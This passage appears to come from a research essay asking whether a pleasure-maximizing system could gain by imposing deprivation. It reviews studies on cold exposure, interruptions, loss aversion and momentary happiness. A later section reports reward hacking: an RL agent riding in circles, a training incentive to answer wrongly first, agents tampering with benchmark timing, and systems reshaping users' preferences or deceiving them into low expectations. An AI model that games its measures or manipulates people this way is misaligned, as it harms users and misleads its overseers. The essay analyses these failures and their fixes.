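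Repeated cold can become harder to bear. In *Hypoxia gradually augments metabolic and thermoperceptual responsiveness to repeated whole‐body cold stress*, people sat in water at 20°C three times in succession. When they breathed normal air, they found the first half hour less pleasant in the second and third baths than in the first. Repeating the cold made the unpleasant part worse, even though putting pains close together is meant to weaken the pain and strengthen the after-effect.

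People often feel better after a single cold bath, as participants did in *Short-Term Head-Out Whole-Body Cold-Water Immersion Facilitates Positive Affect*, but it is less clear that the cold is responsible. In *Cold-water exposure and psychological outcomes in adults*, Ngandeu Schepanski, Batta and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 studies of cold showers, cold baths and winter swimming, with 4,105 participants. Mood improved by an average of 0.36 standard deviations in the five studies that measured it. The improvement fell to 0.15 when they left out studies without a control group, and neither figure was clearly different from zero.

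Those figures are for mood outside the water, so a maximizer would still have to subtract the unpleasantness of getting in. In one large trial of cold showers, participants often described feeling cold for a long time afterwards. If the benefit is this uncertain before subtracting the discomfort, a maximizer has little reason to make people take cold showers.

### What animals learn when pain stops

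Animals can't rate their feelings, but their behavior can show what they associate with the end of pain. *A rift between implicit and explicit conditioned valence* (Andreatta, Mühlberger and colleagues, 2010) explains that fruit flies avoid an odor that came before a painful event and approach one that came after it. In the paper's own experiment with people, signals that had followed pain weakened the startle reflex, as pleasant things do, but participants still rated those signals as negative.

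According to *Memory decay and susceptibility to amnesia dissociate punishment- from relief-learning*, the overall effect of a painful event may depend on whether the bad memory of its start is stronger than the good memory of its end. The bad memory seems to have several advantages. *Reversing Stimulus Timing in Visual Conditioning Leads to Memories with Opposite Valence* describes earlier work in which flies needed more than four rounds of training to become attracted to an odor that followed a shock, and learned less well when the shocks were strong. In *Spaced Training Forms Complementary Long-Term Memories of Opposite Valence in Drosophila*, the attraction faded within 24 hours. People may be similar. In *Acquisition learning is stronger for aversive than appetitive events*, volunteers already in pain from heat and capsaicin, the substance that makes chili peppers hot, learned signals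 for worse pain more strongly than signals for relief.

It makes sense for animals to learn more from danger than from its end, so a stronger memory need not mean a stronger feeling. Attraction is no better a measure of pleasure. In *Wanting what hurts* (2025), researchers stimulated neurons in rats' central amygdala, a brain region involved in motivation and fear. The rats later preferred a chamber with an odor previously paired with a rod that gave electric shocks. An animal may therefore want and seek out something associated with pain, whether or not it enjoys it.

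### When people choose the low

People pay for hot sauce, horror films and marathons. The psychologist Paul Rozin calls this "benign masochism", in which people enjoy sensations that would normally signal danger because they know they are safe. These choices are the best everyday evidence that some lows are worthwhile, but the pleasure doesn't always come from relief.

With frequent exposure, the burn of chili itself may become pleasant. *Spicy Personality* describes a study in which Rozin and Schiller interviewed and tested 57 people in the United States and 63 in a Mexican village. The Mexicans ate chili about three times a day and the Americans only a few times a week, but most people in both groups liked it. Once the burn becomes pleasant, a maximizer would count it as a pleasure rather than a low. The early discomfort can also be small, since Mexican children get used to the heat gradually.

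Fear can be enjoyable in a similar way, up to a point. *The role of excitement and enjoyment through subjective evaluation* describes a study in which people wore heart monitors in a haunted house. They enjoyed it most when their arousal rose moderately. More fear than that made the visit less enjoyable, which is the opposite of what a policy of extreme lows would need. The pleasure may also depend on whether the visitor welcomes the excitement.

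Choosing an experience does not prove that it gives the most total pleasure. After trying all three kinds of exercise, 24 of Jung and colleagues' participants preferred intervals and 13 preferred the moderate session, even though the intervals had felt worse during and just after. The intervals took half as long, and finishing each sprint may have given people a sense of achievement. Remembered ratings also can't replace ratings made at the time, because they change. In *Recall of Affective Responses to Exercise*, people's average rating of the same hard workout was 1.97 after one day and 3.54 after two weeks.

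People seem to enjoy unpleasant experiences less when someone else picks them. *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?* describes an experiment that assigned 400 people to watch television clips with graphic violence, toned-down violence or no violence. People enjoyed the nonviolent clips more than the violent ones. Viewers who choose violent programs might have answered differently, but a system that imposed lows would also be giving people experiences they had not chosen.

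Control can also change how relief feels. In *Doubling Your Payoff*, people received painful heat while playing a wheel of fortune. In some rounds they picked a color and could win a reduction in the heat, and in others they had no choice. The same reduction eased the pain more when they had won it. But when they had picked a color and the heat stayed the same, it felt more intense than in rounds without a choice. In the pain ratings, the effect of losing was much larger than the effect of winning, at 1.13 standard deviations compared with 0.23. A system could make relief feel better by letting people earn it, but their pain could feel worse when they failed.

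Even the participants in the pain experiments had more control than a person managed by such a system. They had agreed to take part and knew the pain would be brief and limited. Jung and colleagues told their cyclists that they could stop at any time. Someone whose dinner disappears without explanation doesn't know when it will return, and may be frightened or angry as well as hungry. If that person would enjoy a fast or a cold swim, the system could offer it and let them quit. People who found the relief too small a reward would then stop, whereas under a fixed schedule the deprivation would continue.

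## Do breaks and contrasts raise total pleasure?

A system could also create contrast without causing pain, for example by pausing a massage or keeping someone from eating chocolate for a week. In several experiments people enjoyed something more after a break, but few of the researchers counted the pleasure lost during it.

### Pausing a massage

In 2008, the marketing researchers Leif Nelson and Tom Meyvis published the best-known experiments on interruptions. In one, described in *Give It Up* (Quoidbach and Dunn, 2013), people had a three-minute massage, either without a pause or with a 20-second break in the middle. Those who had the break rated the massage more highly and would have paid more to repeat it.

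Whether the break increased total pleasure depends partly on whether its 20 seconds replaced part of the massage. If they did, the other 160 seconds had to be 12.5 percent more pleasant to make up for the loss. If the massage ended 20 seconds later instead, people lost no massage time. In both cases, people rated the massage only afterwards, so their ratings may not match the total pleasure they felt during it.

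Breaks seem to have the opposite effect on unpleasant experiences. The Maclean's article *Commercials make TV more enjoyable* reports that people who listened to a vacuum cleaner thought the noise was worse after a break. Kupor (2015) likewise reports that the effect of an interruption in the 2008 experiments depended on whether the task was pleasant. This suggests that a break undoes some of a person's adaptation to an experience, whether good or bad. That is a problem for any schedule that alternates hardship with relief, because each break could make the next spell of hardship harder to bear.

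### Television with and without commercials

Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009), in *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, ran six studies in which people watched a program with or without interruptions and then rated it:

| What people rated | Viewers | Interrupted | Continuous | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An episode of *Taxi*, compared with *Happy Days* | 87 | +0.92 | −0.90 | −5 to +5 |
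| A cartoon sword fight, compared with another clip | 102 | 5.38 | 4.47 | 1 to 7 |
| A documentary about ducks | 140 | 4.13 | 3.54 | 1 to 9 |
| Two documentaries, as one experience | about 130 | 5.20 | 4.62 | 1 to 9 |
| The sword fight, viewers up to 35 | 107 in both age groups | 6.2 | 5.2 | 1 to 9 |
| The sword fight, viewers over 35 | | 5.7 | 6.4 | 1 to 9 |
| A dance video that people tire of | 98 for both videos | 5.35 | 3.41 | 1 to 9 |
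| A dance video that people don't tire of | | 5.15 | 5.38 | 1 to 9 |

The *Taxi* study leaves out some of the drawbacks of commercials because its main question was only about the show. When other students compared the show with the commercials, about two thirds preferred the show. Viewers who saw no commercials also finished a few minutes sooner and could do something else. However, those who saw the commercials gave higher ratings on a combined measure that included how much they had enjoyed taking part.

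The duck study avoids most of this problem because everyone saw the same two commercials. One group saw them during the documentary, and the other saw one before it and one after it. Viewers who watched without interruption liked the second half (3.53) less than the first (4.06). Viewers who were interrupted rated the first half 4.14 and the second 3.94, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

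The study with two documentaries is the most useful for a maximizer because viewers rated the whole experience and gave nothing up. One group watched three minutes about bison and then three minutes about deserts, or the reverse. The other group watched the first half of each and then the second half of each. This second group took a break from one pleasure by switching to another, as in the alternating sequences that Baucells and Sarin recommend for goods that cause satiation.

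The benefit is narrow. Older viewers enjoyed the sword fight less with an interruption, and a fast-paced dance video was no more enjoyable with one. Nelson and colleagues expected both results because they thought an interruption could help only if the viewer's enjoyment was fading. They also warn that long or frequent interruptions would probably annoy people without restoring more enjoyment.

Even this narrow benefit may not be real. FORRT's replication database records a 2019 attempt by Leahy and colleagues to reproduce the result of *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*. They found no significant difference with 380 people. After expanding the sample to 1,125, more people than watched programs in all six original studies combined, they found a significant difference in the opposite direction. An older audience or a livelier program might explain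 the reversal, but an effect that disappears so easily is a poor reason to interrupt what people are watching.

### A week without chocolate

Quoidbach and Dunn tested a longer break. They had 55 students eat a piece of chocolate in the laboratory, and then do so again a week later. In between, 16 of them were to eat no chocolate, 18 received about two pounds of it and were to eat as much as they comfortably could, and 21 had no instructions. After the second piece, the students rated their positive mood from 1 to 5:

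| | No chocolate | No instructions | Plenty of chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days on which they ate chocolate | 0.19 | 3.35 | 6.1 |
| Positive mood after the second piece | 3.07 | 2.64 | 2.56 |
| Change since the first piece | +0.15 | −0.35 | −0.38 |

The students who gave up chocolate were in a better mood than the others and savored the second piece more. But their small improvement since the first piece was not statistically significant. Abstaining seems to have preserved their enjoyment rather than increased it.

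The experiment did not record how anyone felt during the week, so it can't show whether total pleasure rose. Compared with the students who had no instructions, the abstainers gave up chocolate on about three days and gained 0.43 points of mood at the end. As a rough illustration, suppose each piece affects mood for the same length of time. Abstaining was then worthwhile only if chocolate would have added less than about 0.14 points on each of those days and the students didn't miss it.

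Some of them probably did miss it. Nine people did not return for the second session, including 7 of the 23 who had to abstain. The dropouts had given much the same answers as the others at the first session, but people who found the week unpleasant may still have been more likely to drop out. The better mood might also include some pride or relief at having finished. The experiment was small and seems to have no published replication.

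### Which pleasures need a rest?

Pleasures vary widely in how long they take to recover. Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, describes a study in which people ate the same macaroni and cheese once a week for five weeks without tiring of it. But people who heard the chorus of a favorite song 20 times had recovered little of their enjoyment three weeks later. A system that overplayed the song would therefore have to withhold it for more than three weeks to restore most of the enjoyment.

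Simple pleasures seem to need rest the most. Redden thinks a complicated piece of music probably dulls more slowly than a simple one, though few researchers have tested this. The experiments in *Enjoy It Again* (2019) are consistent with this. People enjoyed repeating an experience more than they expected, and the error depended on how complex the experience was. Some repetitions were at least as enjoyable as something new, apparently because people noticed things they had missed. A break from a novel or a friendship might therefore restore little pleasure, since there is still plenty to discover.

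There are also ways to make people tire of a pleasure more slowly without withholding it. Redden describes people who ate the same assortment of jellybeans but tired of them more slowly when the labels named each flavor. Eating more slowly helped too. In another experiment, researchers ran an on-screen clock fast or slow to change how long ago people thought they had last had something, and people were more satiated when they thought less time had passed. If believing that time has passed has some of the effect of a break, a maximizer could adjust the clock instead of scheduling a break.

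These results fit the satiation models and support spacing, rather than deprivation, for massages, songs and sweets.

### Do falls hurt more than equal rises please?

When a person's baseline moves, low periods can also raise total pleasure if a rise is felt more strongly than an equal fall. The oldest evidence comes from a 1942 experiment in which the psychologist Leo Crespi trained rats to run down an alley for food, then gave them all the same medium reward. Rats used to a larger reward ran more slowly than rats that had always had the medium one, while rats used to a smaller reward ran faster. Crespi called the two effects depression and elation.

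Later researchers, notably Charles Flaherty, found that a drop in reward had a more reliable effect than a rise. If drops also affect rats' feelings more than rises do, a cycle of the two would leave the rats worse off. But a rat already running near its top speed can't show much elation by running faster, and running for food may reflect wanting more than liking.

The largest body of human evidence concerns whole economies. In *The asymmetric experience of positive and negative economic growth*, De Neve, Ward and colleagues (2018) used surveys from more than 150 countries, from 2.3 million Americans and from Europe over four decades. They found that well-being was more than twice as sensitive to negative growth as to positive growth. An earlier version (2015) reports that this held for people's feelings as well as their satisfaction with life. At a ratio of 2, a 2 percent contraction would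 lower well-being twice as much as 2 percent growth afterward would raise it.

A recession is an imperfect test of how a loss feels, however, because it also brings layoffs, and people who keep their jobs may worry about losing them. Also, if people expect the economy to grow a little every year, ordinary growth doesn't surprise them, so well-being would respond more to contractions even if people felt good and bad surprises equally strongly.

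Experiments with small sums give much weaker support for the asymmetry. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) report that people's happiness after gains and losses is unrelated to the loss aversion they show when choosing. In one of the experiments behind this conclusion, 51 students received $5 and then tossed a coin to win another $5 or lose $3. They predicted that losing would affect their mood more than winning. But the losers felt better than they had predicted, both immediately and ten minutes later, and there was no sign that losing affected people more than winning.

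Since the loss was smaller than the gain, equal reactions would still mean that each dollar lost counted about 1.67 times as much as each dollar gained. The losers could also easily console themselves that they were still $2 better off than when they arrived, and they mostly reported thinking about that. Someone who loses a comfort they have had for years has no such profit to console them.

Even in choices, loss aversion may depend on the stakes. According to FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, Zeif and Yechiam found no loss aversion for small amounts in five studies, with 2,001 participants, that presented gains and losses symmetrically. They reproduced the earlier finding of loss aversion when they used the original method.

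Whether the dip in the running example raises total pleasure could depend on how much more losses count than gains. With Tversky and Kahneman's gentle curve and losses weighted 2.25 times as heavily as gains, the single dip from 10 to 6 lost 3.59 units of pleasure. With equal weights, the fall would subtract 3.39 and the recovery would add 4.03, for a net gain of 0.64. The dip breaks even when losses count about 1.19 times as much as gains. The recession figures and the coin toss with equal reactions both give ratios well above that, but the symmetrical choice studies suggest a ratio near 1 for small losses.

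### An equation for momentary happiness

All these calculations treat a person's feeling as a response to change. In 2014, Robb Rutledge and colleagues proposed an equation in which expecting something good also makes people happier. Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021), in *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, explain it and repeat the experiment behind it. In each of 150 rounds, 50 people chose between a certain amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, one better and one worse. Every two or three rounds they rated how happy they were at that moment. The equation is:

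happiness = *w*₀ + *w*₁ × certain rewards + *w*₂ × expectations + *w*₃ × surprises

The expectation is the average value of a gamble the person chose, and the surprise is the outcome minus that average. If the person took the certain amount, only the certain reward counts for that round. Each of these terms is a sum over all rounds so far, with the effect of a round *k* rounds ago multiplied by γ^*k*. The number *w*₀ is the person's usual happiness.

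Vanhasbroeck and colleagues found average weights of 14 points per euro for guaranteed rewards, 6 for expectations and 15 for surprises, on a rating scale from 0 to 100. All three weights were above zero, and surprises counted for more than expectations, as Rutledge and colleagues had also found. The average γ was 0.81, so an outcome lost about half its effect in three rounds. On average, the equation accounted for 54 percent of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 47 percent in the original study.

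A gamble between nothing and €0.40 has an expected value of €0.20, which adds 1.2 points. Winning adds another 3, for a total of +4.2, and losing subtracts 3, for a total of −1.8. The average is +1.2, whereas a certain €0.15 would add 2.1 points despite being worth less money. On these figures, a system that gave people uncertain rewards would do worse than one that gave them certain ones, although the participants chose their own gambles and the experiment did not compare the two policies.

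### Why low expectations are not free

Because surprises have a larger weight than expectations, a system might try to keep expectations low and then exceed them. If it convinces someone that the gamble will pay nothing, and the gamble then pays €0.40, the surprise is worth 6 points instead of 3, but the person loses the 1.2 points that came from expecting something. The deception therefore raises the total by 1.8 points, from 4.2 to 6.

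A longer wait could remove the gain. In the experiment, people learned the outcome of a gamble after four seconds. If they lost 1.2 points to gloom in every round they spent expecting nothing, they would lose 3.6 points over three rounds, more than the 3 they gained from the larger surprise.

The deception also can't last if the person learns from experience. If someone's expectations are right on average, their pleasant and unpleasant surprises cancel out. Their average happiness then depends on the quality of what they expect, and the system can raise it only by providing better things.

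Deprivation lowers expectations honestly, by making life worse. The running example shows what this costs if €1 stands for the ceiling and expectations move halfway toward each outcome, like the baseline. The table compares a single dip with staying at €1, in points of happiness:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | All later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received | €0.60 | €1 | €1 | €1 | €1 | |
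| Expected | €1 | €0.80 | €0.90 | €0.95 | rising to €1 | |
| Effect of surprise | −6 | +3 | +1.5 | +0.75 | +0.75 | 0 |
| Effect of lower expectation | 0 | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −2.4 |

The pleasant and unpleasant surprises cancel out, as the gains and losses did in the original example, but the lower expectations reduce total pleasure. Each effect carries over into later rounds, which multiplies the loss by about five. The dip would break even if pleasant surprises counted 1.4 times as much as unpleasant ones. The equation weights them equally, and the evidence from rats and recessions suggests that unpleasant ones count for more.

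### Later versions of the equation

When Vanhasbroeck and colleagues compared nine models of happiness, Rutledge's equation fitted best for only 26 percent of participants. For 20 percent, the best model used only outcomes and ignored expectations, so lowering those people's expectations would not make them happier. Another model, which added a comparison with the best outcome the person could have had, fitted slightly better overall than Rutledge's. Someone whose happiness follows that model would feel worse on learning that the system had withheld a better outcome.

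*Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (2026) adds a term for gradual changes in happiness during the task. In all its gambling data, surprises again counted for more than expectations. In the two studies of *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* (2026), people were also happier when a partner received more. Their own reward accounted for 16 to 20 percent of the variation in their happiness, and the partner's reward for 5 or 6 percent. Depriving one person could therefore make others less happy too.

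The biggest revision comes from *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (2020), which separated the chance of winning from the size of the prize. A model based on how likely people thought they were to win and how surprising the result was accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in happiness. A model based on expected and actual reward size accounted for less than 50 percent.

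If wins feel much the same whatever their size, that is an extreme form of diminishing sensitivity, and it favors one large loss followed by many small wins. But people would soon expect a regular series of wins, and the surprise would fade. The system also doesn't need to take things away to provide wins, because a person can win a card game or solve a crossword without losing anything first.

These experiments didn't measure how feelings change as losses get larger, so the curve for losses could still be steep. But even under the square root, staying at the ceiling was better once each unit of level gave a lasting pleasure of 0.075 units. In Vanhasbroeck and colleagues' results, an expected euro from a gamble adds 0.4 times as much happiness as a surprise euro. That figure comes from small bets over a single session, and someone who has lived at the ceiling for years may enjoy it less.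 The 0.4 would have to fall by more than four fifths, to below 0.075, before the square-root schedule became better.

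## Induced suffering as an alignment failure

On the existing evidence, a maximizer of total pleasure has few good reasons to cause suffering. If a system did so anyway, its measure of pleasure might be wrong, counting the relief but missing the low that came before. Or the measure might be right and the lows might really raise the total, in which case any fault would lie in the objective. Engineers can correct a wrong measure once they notice it, but whether the objective is acceptable is a moral question that better measurement can't answer.

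### Counting the relief and missing the low

In the running example, the dip from 10 to 6 costs the person 4 units of pleasure, and the recovery gives back 4. Suppose the system records only positive feelings, perhaps because it counts smiles or messages of thanks, and unhappy people produce neither:

| | Low | Recovery | Total for one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person feels | −4 | +4 | 0 |
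| What the system records | 0 | +4 | +4 |

Each cycle seems to add 4 units of pleasure, although the person gains nothing. A deeper low looks even better, because taking everything away for one period would lead to a recovery worth +10. If losses hurt twice as much as gains please, the system still records +4, even though each cycle leaves the person 4 units worse off.

This error can happen without anyone intending it. A tutor paid according to the improvement between a first and last test earns more when the first score is low. An app that asks people how they feel only after it has fixed a problem will record a lot of relief and very little of the trouble that came before.

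An investigator could tell the two faults apart by recording how people feel throughout, including the lows, and comparing them with similar people the system left alone. If the deprived people have no more total pleasure than the others, the system either measured their feelings wrongly or predicted them wrongly. If they do have more, the system has followed its instructions.

### Agents that go around in circles

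A learning agent doesn't need to know anything about people to exploit a measure that rewards progress but doesn't penalize decline. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes training an agent to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes that paper's account of the first experiments, which rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

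Klassen works through a simpler case in which an agent loses 1 for every move and earns 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal, so a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. Going forward and back therefore earns 1, and without discounting, an agent that repeats this for long enough earns more than it would by finishing. OpenAI describes a similar failure in a racing game, where an agent went around in circles.

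For a seller, a cycle of bad and good offers can be the best policy. In the coupon model of Baek and colleagues, a run of bad offers makes customers forget the last good one, so the next good one works better. Their proof that such a cycle is optimal includes constant offers as the simplest kind of cycle, so it doesn't show that alternating always beats keeping offers constant. But they also prove that for every cycle of this form, some pattern of customer behavior makes it the only optimal policy.

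Some support for the model comes from an experiment in which 150,000 customers received random coupons for 11 days. People who had seen only small coupons for a week were more than twice as likely to use a small one as people who had recently seen a large one. These figures are noisy because fewer than one customer in a thousand bought anything on a given day.

The retailer used a simpler system. Each day, it predicted how likely each customer was to buy with each coupon and chose the one with the highest expected revenue for that day, subject to a budget. In a 2024 test on 20 million customers, it raised revenue by 4.5 percent over 11 days compared with the retailer's old method. Customers who had recently received a large coupon responded less to another, so the system tended to send them smaller ones afterwards. Their offers therefore went up and down even though the system did not plan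 any cycles. By early 2025, the retailer had dropped the system in favor of giving everyone the largest discount every day, so Baek and colleagues never tested the cycling policy.

### Spoiled answers and slowed clocks

The closest recent parallel to causing a low for the sake of the recovery is in language model training. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, train a model to answer a question, argue against that answer and then give a final answer. Rewarding the model for correcting a wrong first answer creates an incentive to get the first answer wrong. They report that this exploit "has been observed in this codebase", though the accuracy of first answers did not fall in the training runs they describe.

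They also trained models with an earlier method called SCoRe, in which a model answers twice. In the second stage of training, each correct answer earns 1, and the second answer also earns 10 times its improvement on the first. The totals below are an illustration that leaves out a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for the answers | Bonus for progress | Total |
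|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | +10 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A wrong answer followed by a right one earns more than five times as much as two right answers. Abbasloo and Cheng's own method removes this advantage. Under their formula, a model that is right both times and correctly judges the argument against its answer earns 2.4, and a model that starts wrong and recovers can earn at most 2.4.

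It isn't clear that SCoRe led to any spoiling. On one of the two base models, the accuracy of first answers rose from 27.0 to 32.9 percent after SCoRe training, while the other methods reached about 37 percent. But half of the SCoRe training did not reward first answers at all, which could explain the difference, and results varied widely between runs.

Agents that write fast programs are often scored on a program's speed relative to a reference program. They could raise that score by slowing the reference, much as lowering someone's baseline raises the pleasure they feel. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes a test setup that guards against this, though the guard isn't evidence that any agent had tried it.

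Agents have exploited faulty timing. In *CUDA-L1* (2025), 82 of the 250 programs that a trained agent wrote used a loophole that made them look faster than they were. In *InferenceBench* (2026), GPT-5.3 Codex interfered with the measurement in one run, which led to a reported speed of 118 million tokens (pieces of words) per second. That run also had to pass a quality check requiring at least 122 correct answers out of 500, and it got exactly 122.

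None of these cases shows an AI causing suffering for the sake of relief. The bicycle agent and the exploit that Abbasloo and Cheng describe have the same structure as a cycle of lows and recoveries, but nobody suffered in them. The timing cases show only that capable agents exploit wrong measures.

### Gaining by changing the person

Even a measure that is accurate at every moment can reward a system for changing the person it serves. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose preferences, beliefs and emotions can change, partly because of the system's actions. One possible objective adds up how satisfied a person is at each moment, by the standards they hold at that moment. A system with this objective has an incentive to give people standards that are easier to satisfy.

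In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first exposure scores −100, but it turns Bob into a believer who values each later exposure at +100. The total score is zero after two exposures and positive from the third.

Carroll and colleagues study simple cases in which a system can change a person once and permanently. They prove that a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change if the person's average satisfaction afterward would be higher than the best average possible without it. A long enough future outweighs any fixed initial loss. By the same reasoning, a patient pleasure maximizer would inflict any finite amount of pain that permanently raised a person's average pleasure. Repeated pain in Solomon's theory nearly fits this pattern, but its benefit fades if the pain stops recurring.

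The scores can't show whether such a change is good. A child who hates the first swimming lesson and loves all the later ones could have the same scores as Bob. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story with the same numbers as their example can make the influence seem desirable.

They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgment counts, and find a weakness in each:

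| Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards changing the person |
| The person at the end | Ignores what they wanted earlier, so it rewards winning them over |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early views or make the later person miserable |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them develop in better ways |
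| The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | May allow little except inaction |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Misses later harm |
| One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

Deprivation would be especially easy to justify if a schedule were judged by the person's opinion of it at the end. A system that asked for approval only after the relief could get it even if the schedule had lowered total pleasure. Similarly, most people in the cold-water experiment chose to repeat the trial with more pain.

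### Is a repaid low acceptable?

Suppose that gains count double, so that the dip from 10 to 6 causes 4 units of suffering and the return to 10 causes 8 units of pleasure, and that the system has measured both correctly. Whether scheduling the dip is an alignment failure depends partly on what the designers wanted. If they would have refused the schedule had they foreseen it, their instructions failed to express their aims. If they wanted the largest total whatever it took, the system is aligned with them, and the question is whether they were right to want that.

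A hedonist believes that pleasure and pain are all that ultimately make a life go well or badly. Hedonists who also think that people should have as much pleasure as possible have to accept this low. If the person ends up with 4 more units of pleasure than they would otherwise have had, protecting them from the low would deprive them of those units. Epicurus, himself a hedonist, wrote that we often choose pains when a greater pleasure follows.

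But a hedonist can still reject most such schedules. The sum has to include the fear of the next low and the anger of someone who finds out that the system caused the last one. The system also has to compare the low with the best alternative rather than with doing nothing. If a walk with a friend would add 5 units, then causing the low produces 1 unit less. These objections depend on the facts, and they fail if the low still produces more total pleasure than any alternative.

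Other views give suffering more weight than pleasure. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1945 that, morally speaking, pleasure cannot outweigh pain. On a milder view, a unit of suffering might count as much as two units of pleasure. The low would then score −8 and the relief +8, so the system would gain nothing by causing the low. This moral weight is separate from loss aversion, which affects how strongly a person feels a loss and is already included in the 4 units of suffering.

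The strictest version of this view would forbid a brief chill before a wonderful swim. In 1958, the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that if only suffering counted, a ruler who could painlessly kill everyone ought to do it. Giving suffering a more moderate weight avoids these conclusions, but someone has to decide how large that weight should be. One could also give priority only to severe suffering, which would rule out torture but permit a late dinner.

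For many people, consent matters more than the size of the weight. If someone locks a friend out in the rain so that the friend will enjoy the fire more, the friend could reasonably complain, even if they enjoyed the fire more than they disliked the rain. A hedonist would say that being locked out feels worse than choosing to walk in the rain, and that the sum should include the difference. Those who value consent think that locking the friend out is wrong whatever the sum is.

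Imposing pain without consent is sometimes acceptable. Parents take small children to be vaccinated, for example, because vaccination prevents a greater harm that exists whether or not the parents act, and the child is too young to decide. A system that deprives a competent adult of company creates the problem it then relieves, and the adult is able to decide.

The objection is stronger when one person suffers and someone else enjoys the contrast, because the person who suffers gets nothing in return. A maximizer treats this case the same as one in which the 4 units of suffering and the 8 units of pleasure belong to one person. John Rawls argued in 1971 that utilitarianism overlooks this difference because it treats the gains and losses of separate people as if they all belonged to one life.

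A plan that makes some people miserable so that others feel better by comparison uses misery as its means, which many people find worse than causing misery as a side effect. Defenders of maximizing total pleasure can reply that governments often harm some people to benefit others, as when a new road brings noise to the houses beside it. But the road would be just as useful if the neighbors didn't mind the noise, whereas the plan works only if someone is badly off and others know it.

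Sympathy might reduce the benefit, since people tend to be less happy when others do badly. But this offers little protection, because a maximizer would then have a reason to pick victims nobody cared about. Some of the evidence on comparison suggests that an imagined low works as well as a real one. If so, the maximizer could avoid the problem entirely by using a fictional victim.

### Charging for decline

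The most direct repair for a wrong measure is to charge for worsening as much as improvement earns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general form. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, such as how close it is to the goal. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives an extra reward:

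extra reward = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Without discounting, γ is 1, and the extra rewards around any closed loop cancel, as the changes in drive do over a cycle of thirst and drinking. In Klassen's example, a step forward still earns 2, but a step back now loses 4, so going back and forth loses 2. Yoshida and colleagues note that the reward in the drive model is related to this formula.

The γ in the formula is essential when rewards are discounted. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an agent moves from a potential of 0 to 3, then back to 0 on the next step. If it received only the difference in potential, it would earn 3 and then lose 3, but the loss would be discounted to 2.7, leaving a profit of 0.3. With the correct formula, it earns 2.7 and then loses 3, which is again discounted to 2.7, so it makes no profit.

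Ng and colleagues proved that adding a reward of this form never changes which policy is best, and that any other kind of added reward might, unless the designer knows more about the task. A bonus for progress that takes this form therefore creates no new reason to cause suffering. But if lows do raise the total under the original objective, the best policy will still include them.

Measurement of pleasure must also begin before the deprivation. SCoRe's bonus penalizes a decline between the two answers as much as it rewards an improvement, yet it still favors a wrong first answer because nothing penalizes the model for starting badly. Similarly, a system that began measuring someone's pleasure only after taking their things away would not be penalized for the loss.

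A formula also cannot penalize a decline that the measure misses, and correcting the measure may not fix it for long. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a language model trained to get high scores from a reward model, a program trained to score answers as people would. The reward model's scores kept rising, while results on a separate benchmark rose at first and then fell. The researchers retrained the reward model to correct the faults they had found, but the same thing happened again, mostly through different faults.

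### Discounts, weights and floors

If the person feels gains and losses equally, any discounting makes the dip a net loss. If gains count double, the dip is a net loss only when the discount factor γ is below two thirds per period, which means a pleasure ten periods away counts for less than 2 percent of its size. A system that discounted this steeply would neglect almost everything else that mattered to the person's future.

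A small change in how heavily the maximizer discounts the future can also reverse the result. With the invented numbers used for Solomon's theory, an endless series of pains totals about −1.4 at a discount factor of 0.9 per exposure, but about +347 at 0.99.

Discounting also encourages harm when the pleasure comes first. With a discount factor of 0.9 per period, a system would accept 6 units of suffering two periods from now for 5 units of pleasure today, because the suffering would count as only 4.86. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which attracts people now but makes them trust the recommendations less later. They say YouTube explored systems that planned further ahead partly to avoid clickbait.

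Giving suffering extra weight works directly against lows, but the weight needed depends on how people feel:

| How the person feels | Suffering | Pleasure afterwards | Lows stop paying when the weight is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root, losses doubled, dip from 10 to 6 | 4 | 4.83 | 1.21 |
| After-effect 1.4 times the pain | 10 | 14 | 1.4 |
| In proportion, gains doubled, dip from 10 to 6 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
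| Square root, losses doubled, fall of 9 reversed in 900 steps | 6 | 90 | 15 |

A designer who didn't know which row was right might choose a weight of 15 to be safe, but the system could then score higher by keeping a person unconscious. If an ordinary day contained 20 units of pleasure and 2 of suffering, it would score −10 at that weight, while an unconscious day would score 0. Extra weight also does nothing about suffering that the measure misses, because that suffering is counted as zero.

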